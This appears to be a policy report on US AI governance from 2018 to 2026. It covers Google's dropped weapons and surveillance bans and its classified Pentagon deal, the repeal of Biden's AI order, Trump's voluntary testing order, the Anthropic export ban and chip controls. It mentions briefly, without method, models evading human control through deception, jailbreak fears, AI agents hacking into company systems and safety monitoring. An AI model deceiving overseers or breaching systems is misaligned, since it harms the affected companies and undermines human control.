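Google kept the cost-benefit test almost word for word. In 2018 a project had to pass that test and also stay off the list of banned uses, whereas now it only has to pass the test. The edit therefore repealed the bans on weapons and surveillance, and replaced the ban on human rights grounds with a weaker promise of suitable procedures.

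### Google's reasons and its critics

Manyika and Hassabis began by writing that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose platform with billions of users. A company that sells such a platform could fairly object to being held answerable for every use, since it can't foresee them all, but the 2018 rule was narrower. It applied to technologies built or used mainly to injure people, and Google had already promised to consider whether it was offering a general tool or building a custom one. The spread of AI might justify a sharper line between those two kinds of work, but it doesn't explain why Google should be free to build weapons itself.

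They also pointed to common standards published since 2018 by the G7 group of rich democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and individual governments. Such standards would be a good reason for a company to retire its own list if they contained the same bans, but Manyika and Hassabis did not identify one that did. Their example was a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, on which Google had based its annual report. A company can use a shared framework to assess risks and still rule out some uses in advance.

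Their third reason was competition. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". This is the most serious argument for removing the ban on weapons. A democracy whose best AI companies refuse all weapons work may be worse at defending itself, and Maven shows that one company's refusal need not stop a project. The pledge had therefore failed if its purpose was to keep AI out of targeting. But it had kept Google's own employees and products out for a time, and if that was its purpose, the existence of other suppliers was no reason to give it up.

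Even if the argument about rivals is granted, Turner finds it insufficient. He argues that a company can help a democracy compete by supplying missile defence while refusing to supply targeting without human control. The argument is an even weaker reason to drop the surveillance clause, since Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms. Manyika and Hassabis themselves wrote that Google's work would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A company that means to keep to those principles gives up little by keeping the exclusion.

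So the reasons support a narrower ban on weapons and no change to the ban on abusive surveillance. Google could reply that a narrower ban is hard to write. For example, somebody has to decide what counts as human control, and a military customer will want as few conditions as possible. Other companies have also had to face this practical difficulty, but the post doesn't discuss it.

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February 2025. They complained that the new language gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked seven questions, including why Google had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance, whether it was already developing either, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They requested answers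 by 7 March, but senators writing on their own cannot compel a company to reply.

The privacy group EPIC had objected two weeks earlier in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to honour the old ones, because armed forces were already using AI in airstrikes and other operations that harmed civilians. This evidence of harm is relevant to how armies use AI, but EPIC did not answer the argument that armies would buy the technology elsewhere.

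### The classified agreement of April 2026

Turner writes that in January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". It soon threatened Anthropic, which refused to drop its own limits on military use. More than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder. About 250 also petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in March signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic.

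Some defence officials also hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Maven in 2018 and might back out again, according to a New York Times article of 18 March that Turner quotes.

Turner spent his holidays writing a narrower alternative contract. His 25-page proposal ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people who were not under specific suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two members from the cloud division, would advise on contracts and could delay one by at most ten days. Management could overrule it but would have to disclose that to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy employees. According to Turner, they had not evaluated it when Google signed.

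Google signed the Pentagon agreement on 27 April 2026, the same day that more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Over 20 of those employees were directors or vice presidents, Financial Express reported. The employees argued that on a classified network the company would neither know about harmful uses nor have "the power to stop them" in time. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes the agreement as an amendment to an existing $200 million contract, one of several the Pentagon had made with AI companies.

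The agreement clearly exists. Google told reporters that it supports government agencies on "both classified and non-classified projects", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The exact terms are less certain. The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and most of what outsiders know comes from an unnamed source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. A second source confirmed the main term to Axios, as reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

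| Reported term | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". | Google cannot refuse a lawful use that it finds objectionable. | The Information; a separate source told Axios "all lawful use" |
| The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. | This expresses a wish more than a duty. | The Information for the wording; Google has publicly stated the same position |
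| Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". | Google has no say over particular operations. | The Information |
| Google will help to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. | Military users may receive answers that the public version refuses. | The Information |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the words "should not be used for" carry no legal weight, so the Pentagon could ignore them without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. OpenAI, by comparison, says it kept "full discretion" over the safety mechanisms in its own Pentagon agreement, according to Axios.

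The reported terms are weaker than the 2018 text in two further ways. In 2018, Google judged surveillance by international norms, wherever it took place. The contract language covers only domestic surveillance, and the general test is whether a use is lawful, which in practice the government's own lawyers will decide first.

Google did turn down some weapons work in the same months. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarises.

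### Departures and the current principles

The 2026 letter against classified work had roughly a seventh as many signatures as the Maven letter, and it changed nothing. Some of the people who objected later left Google. According to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June. Turner left the same month. The researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned in October, followed by Liguori, who had temporarily stopped work the day after the agreement became public.

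Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, as quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google responded that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its AI principles.

Dean's departure in August 2026 was the most prominent and is the hardest to interpret. In 2018 he, Hassabis and DeepMind as an organisation had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner welcomed his leaving as consistent with that pledge but acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees were also unhappy about delayed models and other exits, so the dispute over defence contracts was one grievance among several. These losses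 hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers, but it is unclear how much of the damage came from breaking the pledge.

The principles have no recorded changes since the 2025 edit. ConductAtlas, an automated policy-monitoring service, captured the cost-benefit wording again on 24 September 2026 and had logged no change by 21 October. Google called the principles its "north star standards" in a February 2026 report, according to PC Gamer.

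Turner quotes Hassabis telling staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is roughly true of the cost-benefit test but false of the list of excluded applications, which Google removed on the day Hassabis announced the update.

### Whether the deletion led to new work

Most of the evidence suggests that Google had changed its practice before it deleted the pledge. It had taken on Nimbus and returned to Pentagon contracting about three years earlier. The classified agreement came almost 15 months after the deletion and followed a Pentagon demand to all its AI contractors. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to supply models for classified use, so the pressure on Google did not depend on the wording of its principles.

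Google might have signed the agreement even with the old list in place. Its Gemini models are general-purpose products, and company lawyers could have argued that causing injury was not their principal purpose or use. That argument would have been uncomfortable, because Google would have been promising the public not to deploy AI for weapons while giving the Pentagon a product whose uses it could not see or veto. Employees could have cited a specific sentence from the list against the contract, and internal reviewers would have had to explain why it did not apply.

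Now the reviewers need only judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Turner points out that they can't do this properly for a classified agreement, because nobody at Google will know what the military does with the models. If Google banned certain uses, it could at least write those bans into a contract before the models are moved to a closed network.

The drone contest is the best sign that the deletion may have made new work possible. Software to control autonomous drone swarms is close to what Google ruled out in 2018, at least if the drones carry weapons, and Google would probably not have entered with that rule still on its website. Its withdrawal after an ethics review suggests that project reviewers still apply part of the old limit out of habit. Google can drop that habit as easily as it dropped the text, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

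## The US executive order on AI safety and its repeal, 2023 to 2025

President Trump revoked the main federal guardrail on AI, Executive Order 14110, two weeks before Google deleted its list of excluded applications. President Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023, so it was in force for 448 days. It covered subjects from biological weapons to robocalls. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, counts instructions to more than 20 agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days. Only a small part of the order bound companies directly.

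### The reporting duty

The part that did bind them concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to make developers of such models report three things:

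- their plans for training, and how they protect the process from attackers
- who holds the model's weights, and how they keep them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and what the company did in response

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the machines were and how powerful they were.

A model's danger is hard to predict before training, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own criteria. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre with fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed it would reach 10²⁶ operations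 in about 12 days, but in practice it would take longer because clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

The order required companies to report to the government, but they could train and release a model without a licence, whatever the tests had found. Until NIST, the US standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, developers had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

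Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a President collect information from industry to judge whether it can support national defence. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose their work.

### Instructions to agencies

Most of the order told officials to write guidelines, run pilot projects or prepare reports, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. The table shows how far the main provisions applied to companies.

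| Provision | Who had to act first | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Commerce Department | Binding on developers and cluster owners |
| Reports on foreign customers who train large models on US cloud services | Commerce Department | None until Commerce finished a regulation |
| Guidelines for safe development and red-team testing | NIST | Voluntary |
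| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Department of Homeland Security | Voluntary at first, but agencies were to take steps towards making them compulsory |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office | Indirect, through government contracts |

NIST had 270 days to produce its guidelines, including an addition to its risk management framework to cover generative AI. The Energy Department also had 270 days to develop a plan for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

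The rules on government use were more demanding. Within 150 days, OMB had to tell agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to adopt minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards Biden suggested included checking data quality, looking for discrimination, monitoring systems after launch, and letting people ask a human to reconsider a decision. These rules could matter a great deal to someone applying for a benefit, but they did not restrict what private developers could build.

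### One line in a list

*Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes the repeal as a campaign promise that Trump kept. The Republican Party had included it in its platform in July 2024, so anyone who wanted to save the order had at least six months' warning. But the repeal depended on the election result, and agencies and companies could not tell from the platform what would replace the order.

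On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order revoking 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order 59th and gives only its number, date and title. In the introduction, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI.

The revocation took effect that day. Congress did not vote on it or hold a hearing, and the White House did not ask for comments. The Federal Register printed the text eight days later.

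Revoking the order did not cancel what agencies had done under it, so Trump told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. On 23 January he signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, which required a separate review for AI. Biden's order had already been revoked by then, though people sometimes credit the second order with the repeal, partly because its opening section mentions revoking existing AI policies.

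The text in the Federal Register (2025) assigned the AI review to three White House advisers, responsible for science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security. They had to identify any action that was or might be an obstacle to "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they were to grant every available exemption, so a rule could lose its force before it was formally repealed.

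Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. He set no deadline for the wider review and did not require the advisers to publish their findings, so it is hard for outsiders to find out what happened to the smaller projects under Biden's order.

### What happened to each part

By January 2025 much of the order's work had moved into surveys, memoranda and institutions that did not depend entirely on it.

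| Part | Legal support besides the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports from developers | Defense Production Act | Ended at once, though the power to ask remained |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Defense Production Act | Unfinished, so it never took effect |
| OMB's memoranda on federal use | Statutes on government AI | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce's existing powers | Renamed, with a new mission, in June 2025 |
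| Published guidelines and reports | NIST's and other agencies' existing powers | Remained available to use |

Commerce had started on the reporting duty quickly. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing large models or planning to. It did not propose a permanent system until 11 September, in the Federal Register (2024).

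Under this proposal, a company would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The proposal also raised the connection speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

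The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce did not finish the rule in the 101 days before Trump took office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the rule as unfinished that November. The delay mattered because Commerce would have had to go through the full rulemaking procedure again to repeal a final rule.

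Even a final rule might not have ensured that the reports continued. Five days before the inauguration, Commerce issued a rule on exports of advanced AI technology, with compliance required from 15 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office responsible for both measures, later announced that it would rescind the export rule and that its staff should not enforce it in the meantime.

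The repeal left Commerce's power to send surveys intact. President Obama had delegated that power to the department in 2012, in an order that Trump's repeal did not cover. Commerce could have kept questioning AI developers, but it had little reason to after Trump cancelled the instruction. A later President could quickly revive the survey under the same law.

#### The AI Safety Institute

Revoking Biden's order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. NIST already had a role in AI under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026).

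Congress had not established the US AI Safety Institute by statute, so the Commerce Department could change its purpose without asking Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on testing and voluntary agreements with developers, but directed it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He also gave it the task of defending US companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

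This changed more than the name, but it left much of the technical work in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from "safety", which includes whether a model follows human values, to "security", which includes protecting it from outside attack. Some dangers fall under both headings, such as a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon, and testers can look for that ability under either one. Work on whether models deceive their developers is easier to neglect under the narrower mission, unless officials also treat it as a matter of national security.

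#### Rules for the government's own use

OMB issued its main memorandum on 28 March 2024, the day it was due, and another on buying AI later that year. Both stayed in force for 73 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, because he had asked OMB to revise them instead of cancelling them. OMB issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

The new memoranda kept many of the old requirements but weakened some and delayed others. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI uses, and test and monitor systems with serious effects on people. OMB merged the old categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one called "high-impact AI", and dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place, although the old memorandum's deadline had passed in December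 2024.

One reason so much survived is that Biden's order built on one that Trump had signed in December 2020, which already required agencies to list their uses of AI. Congress put that requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. So the new administration kept a practice that its own party had helped start and that the law already required.

#### Finished work

The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in 2023 that the order's deadlines would run out just before the next presidential election. This timing protected much of the work, because a repeal could not undo reports that were already finished. NIST published its additional guidance on generative AI in July 2024, and companies could keep using it after the repeal, though it had always been voluntary.

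The 10²⁶ threshold also outlived the order, because California adopted the same figure in SB 53.

Trump at first kept Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building data centres and their power supplies. Frazier attributes this to Trump's wish to see the AI industry grow. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* records that he released his AI action plan on the same day.

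### The case for repeal

Supporters of the repeal argued that the order burdened companies, stretched the President's powers and could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The evidence that the reporting duty alone was a heavy burden is weak. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024 and that the new reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That equals the work of two or three full-time employees, shared among some of the richest companies in the world. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the reporting burden would still be small for these companies.

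The worry that Biden's order would lead to further regulation is more persuasive. The order gave agencies until late December 2024 to take steps towards making the infrastructure guidelines compulsory. The Commerce Department could also change the reporting thresholds as technology advanced. A company might reasonably have seen the first survey as the start of a larger system of regulation and preferred to stop it early.

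The objection about presidential power concerns the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, stresses that Biden relied on a "Cold War–era law" meant to secure the nation's defence. Presidents usually invoke it to obtain vaccines or munitions, and its connection to safety tests on a commercial chatbot is not obvious. The Commerce Department argued that makers of weapons and cybersecurity tools would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could justify demanding information about almost any important technology. People who trusted Biden with that power might not have wanted his successor to have it.

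Another objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, raised the use of such thresholds as a problem in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. A more efficient developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The order partly accounted for this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. Still, missing some dangerous models was a reason to improve the threshold, whereas abolishing the duty meant that the government missed all of them unless companies volunteered.

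The argument about China is also a weak objection to the reporting duty, because American companies could train and release models without waiting for approval, and a quarterly email would hardly have slowed them down. Espionage is a stronger concern. The reports would have put the locations of major computing clusters and details of the defences around model weights in one government system, which foreign spies would have had good reason to attack. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

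### What the government could no longer see

Critics of the repeal feared that officials would learn about a dangerous model too late. Under the proposed rule, officials would have known about large training runs up to six months ahead and seen the results of tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such results private, especially bad ones.

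Voluntary agreements filled part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. This was in one respect better than the reporting duty, because government testers could examine a model themselves instead of reading the company's account. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public. Trump's June 2026 order, which asks companies to submit models for review, is also voluntary.

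The repeal took away little existing oversight. Commerce had collected one round of survey answers, and it wrote in September 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty would have become more valuable as companies trained larger models, and Commerce expected it to cover more of them within a few years. The repeal ended the system before the models it was designed for had arrived.

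### Why Congress did not make the order permanent

If Congress had put the reporting duty in a statute, repealing it would probably have taken 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. Trump could still have failed to enforce the law, but companies would still have been legally required to report, and a later administration could have resumed enforcement.

While the order was in force, Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so any law to make the order permanent needed support from both parties. After July 2024, a House Republican who voted for such a law would have been voting against the party's platform. The order may also have made Democrats less eager to legislate, since they were already getting the reports they wanted. These explanations are inferences, but they fit how Congress spent its time. The House's AI task force, led by one member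 from each party, published its report only in December 2024, weeks before the repeal. The report contained 66 findings and 89 nonbinding recommendations.

A narrower law looked more achievable in 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills that would have given the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, a basis in statute. Neither bill received a vote of the full House or Senate. If either had become law, the Commerce Department could still have changed the institute's priorities, but not the duties set by Congress.

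Statutory powers can also expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that most powers in the Defense Production Act were due to end on 30 September 2026. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill to extend them by five years, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. If the power to collect information lapsed, a President would need another law to restore Biden's reporting duty.

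## How US federal safeguards changed again in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office. He signed his own order on testing frontier models 498 days later, a gap longer than Biden's order had been in force, and made the testing voluntary. Ten days after that, his administration used export law to make a leading AI company withdraw its two newest models. Officials can therefore restore a guardrail quickly if they already have the legal power to impose it. Creating a lasting system of legal duties takes much longer, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

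### The order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much to change the administration's mind. In April 2026 the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early draft would have made government testing compulsory.

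Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed it that day. He said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He argued that companies could now run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. Such a review puts very little burden on a company, but it also leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

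The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the system, including a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early, so a developer could offer one day or none. Trump also added a clause saying that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

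The table compares this system with the duties that Trump repealed in 2025.

| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 to 2025 | Trump's order, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None; developers may take part |
| Models covered | Public threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Classified threshold that depends on skill at cyberattacks |
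| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and the company's test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report their location and power | No provision |
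| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's system shares an advantage with the earlier voluntary agreements, which is that officials test the models themselves. Its threshold also depends on what a model can do. In most other respects it is weaker than Biden's system. A model that is poor at hacking but good at designing viruses could fall outside it, and companies don't have to tell officials about a model until it is almost ready.

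### A guardrail that outsiders cannot inspect

Secrecy makes the new system hard to judge. The White House has withheld the whole framework, although the good reasons for secrecy apply only to some cyber tests, which attackers could learn from and developers could train a model to pass. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House went through the draft with several large technology companies on 4 August and had no plans to show it to the public. In September the framework was still confidential, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether the companies had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

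The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials could therefore drop a test from the framework or raise the threshold without outsiders noticing, whereas the repeal of Biden's order was published in the Federal Register.

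In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out a related weakness: the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, since these do not depend on money from AI developers. She also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears an administration could use the choice of partners to punish companies it dislikes.

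### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone late that Friday. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

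Anthropic obeyed but disagreed, arguing that the finding concerned a narrow potential jailbreak and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a "statutory process" with clear rules and technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than Trump's order by calling for compulsory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

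The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

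This makes the June order less voluntary in practice than on paper. Trump's clause against compulsory clearance covers only one section of that order and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law. A developer that refuses a review now knows that officials have shut down a competitor's products without notice. That threat may produce more cooperation than Biden's reporting duty did, but it is a poor basis for a lasting guardrail. Officials published no standard for imposing or lifting the ban, so companies cannot tell what would trigger another one.

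### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

After the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in which AI agents hacked into companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page safety agreement on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder.

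The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and oversees repairs.

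These steps go further than the June order because they apply while a company is still training a model and cover more than cyberattacks. The third step may be the most useful, since developers otherwise assess their own work. But the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

Outside evaluators told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that the companies they assess hold most of the power and that conflicts of interest are possible. The science of testing is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to know whether test results reveal much about a model's behaviour in other settings. Even an honest audit could therefore miss the kind of failure that led to the accord.

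Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agreement raises the possibility of turning its steps into law only "over time". A company that dropped its outside auditor would break no federal duty under the agreement, though it might still violate other laws. Illinois requires safety audits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the agreement, the FTC could plausibly treat the claim as deceptive.

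The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could ease the rivalry that makes each company reluctant to slow down alone, but competition law is an obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Unlike a promise at the White House, a statute could give companies a clear exemption for safety agreements.

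Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Force first met in late October to discuss how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around 1 February 2027. Trump did not tell the Force to check whether the six companies keep their promises, at least in the instructions Crowell & Moring describe.

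### Chip exports to China

Limits on chip exports have changed direction more often than any other federal AI guardrail. They are meant to slow Chinese AI development by restricting China's access to the processors that train and run large models. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, so the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them without first asking for public comment.

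| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department issues the "diffusion rule", which caps advanced chip exports to most countries. | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it. | Looser |
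| July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised to license H20 sales. | Looser |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. | Looser |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese developers' use of rented chips in overseas data centres. | Tighter |

The government dropped the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with most of it, and the halt on H20 sales lasted about three months. The H200 decision was potentially more serious because that chip is much better suited to training large models. According to Lau and colleagues, it followed months of lobbying by Huang. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

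However, none of those chips had shipped as of May. Commerce can reverse its decision by suspending or revoking a licence before the chips are delivered. Once they are running in a Chinese data centre, a new rule can't bring them back, though it can stop further sales and perhaps block repairs and replacements. The 880,000 figure therefore shows how far the government was willing to loosen the guardrail, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

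Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. It is unclear whether any of the chips were shipped between May and the halt. If none were, the loosening of December 2025 had little lasting effect through H200 sales, but if a tenth were, Chinese companies would have gained 88,000 advanced chips for as long as the hardware lasts.

Rented computing power falls in between. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can cut off a Chinese customer the day a rule changes, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained there. The interim rule of 16 November dealt with this loophole. A week later Commerce added seven South-East Asian companies to a list of businesses that need special permission to buy US technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

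Both parties in Congress now want to make the limits harder to loosen. Lawmakers have been trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year despite other disagreements. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely. A later administration could not then approve such sales by itself, as Trump's did in December 2025, but it also could not easily respond if the ban failed or Chinese chips caught up.

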